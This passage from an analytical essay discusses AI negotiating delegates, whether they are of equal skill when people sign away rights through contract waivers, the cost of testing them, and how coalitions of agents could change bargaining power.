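The testing itself is feasible. If 20 approved delegates each bargained with every delegate, including a copy of itself, in both roles, there would be 400 pairings, or 4,000 across ten kinds of contract. If results typically varied by 25 percentage points around the average, an examiner would need about 600 negotiations per pairing to measure the average split to within two points. That makes 2.4 million negotiations, about thirteen times as many as in the 2025 AI negotiation competition. The examiner would have to repeat part of the work whenever a developer updated a delegate.

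Delegates with the same average score might still not be equally skilled at negotiating a particular clause. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same negotiation game. People and models had similar overall gains, but the models traded cautiously and made many concessions, while the people took more risks. Likewise, two delegates could have the same average score even if one usually gave way when the other insisted on a waiver.

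A test of the model alone would also miss the lender's private data, the instructions it gives the model and the computing power it uses. The examiner would need to test the whole system exactly as the lender used it. A lender could submit a weaker version for testing and bargain with a stronger one, much as Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests.

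Somebody would have to decide whether the delegates were equal, and it seems fair to make the lender prove that they were. American law similarly puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on a worker's waiver of an age-discrimination claim. But a lender that might lose this argument in court five years later will not reduce the interest rate by much today. The borrower would then get less for giving up her right than she would if the waiver were reliable, and waivers would lose much of the benefit that justified allowing them.

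Because the rule would let a borrower keep her right by choosing a weak delegate, a lender that wanted waivers would accept only borrowers with approved delegates. Poorer borrowers might then have to pay for a better delegate before they could sign the right away.

Even a correct certificate of equal skill applies only to the day of signing. Suppose that in 2026 equally skilled delegates negotiate a contract in which a worker promises to stay with a company for five years. In 2029 the company wants to change her hours, and by then it has a much better delegate. She has to negotiate the change through whatever delegate she can afford, and she has given up the right to leave.

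### A cheap delegate compared with none

Pattison and colleagues note that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now serve mainly the wealthy, so many people with a second-rate delegate would otherwise have had no help at all. Unequal delegates might therefore leave society more equal than it is today, because the gap between a company's legal department and a tired customer is already very large.

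Project Deal does not test this, because everyone in it traded through an agent. Zhu and colleagues provide a little evidence. In the negotiations used for the comparison, GPT-3.5, one of the weakest models they tested, got an average of 3% off the retail price when buying from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 got 6% when buying from the same seller. A shopper who hates haggling and pays full price would have been better off with either model, provided the weak one did not blunder in some other way.

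Participants in Project Deal also valued the service, and 46% said they would pay for it. Their agents sold things that might otherwise have sat unused. In trades like these, a client can lose a few dollars to a better agent and still be glad of the trade.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier takes the most optimistic view, that agents could reduce inequality by helping people act together. If a factory wanted to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and demand one price for their consent. That would give people in a poor neighbourhood bargaining power that none of them has alone. For some community decisions, Krier would give everyone an equal vote so that wealth could not decide the result.

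A coalition improves its members' bargaining position as well as their skill, so it helps them more than giving each of them a slightly better model would. It would work best where the other side has to deal with those particular people, as the factory does with its neighbours. It would help borrowers spread across a country less, because they are easier to replace and lenders' agents can form coalitions just as quickly.
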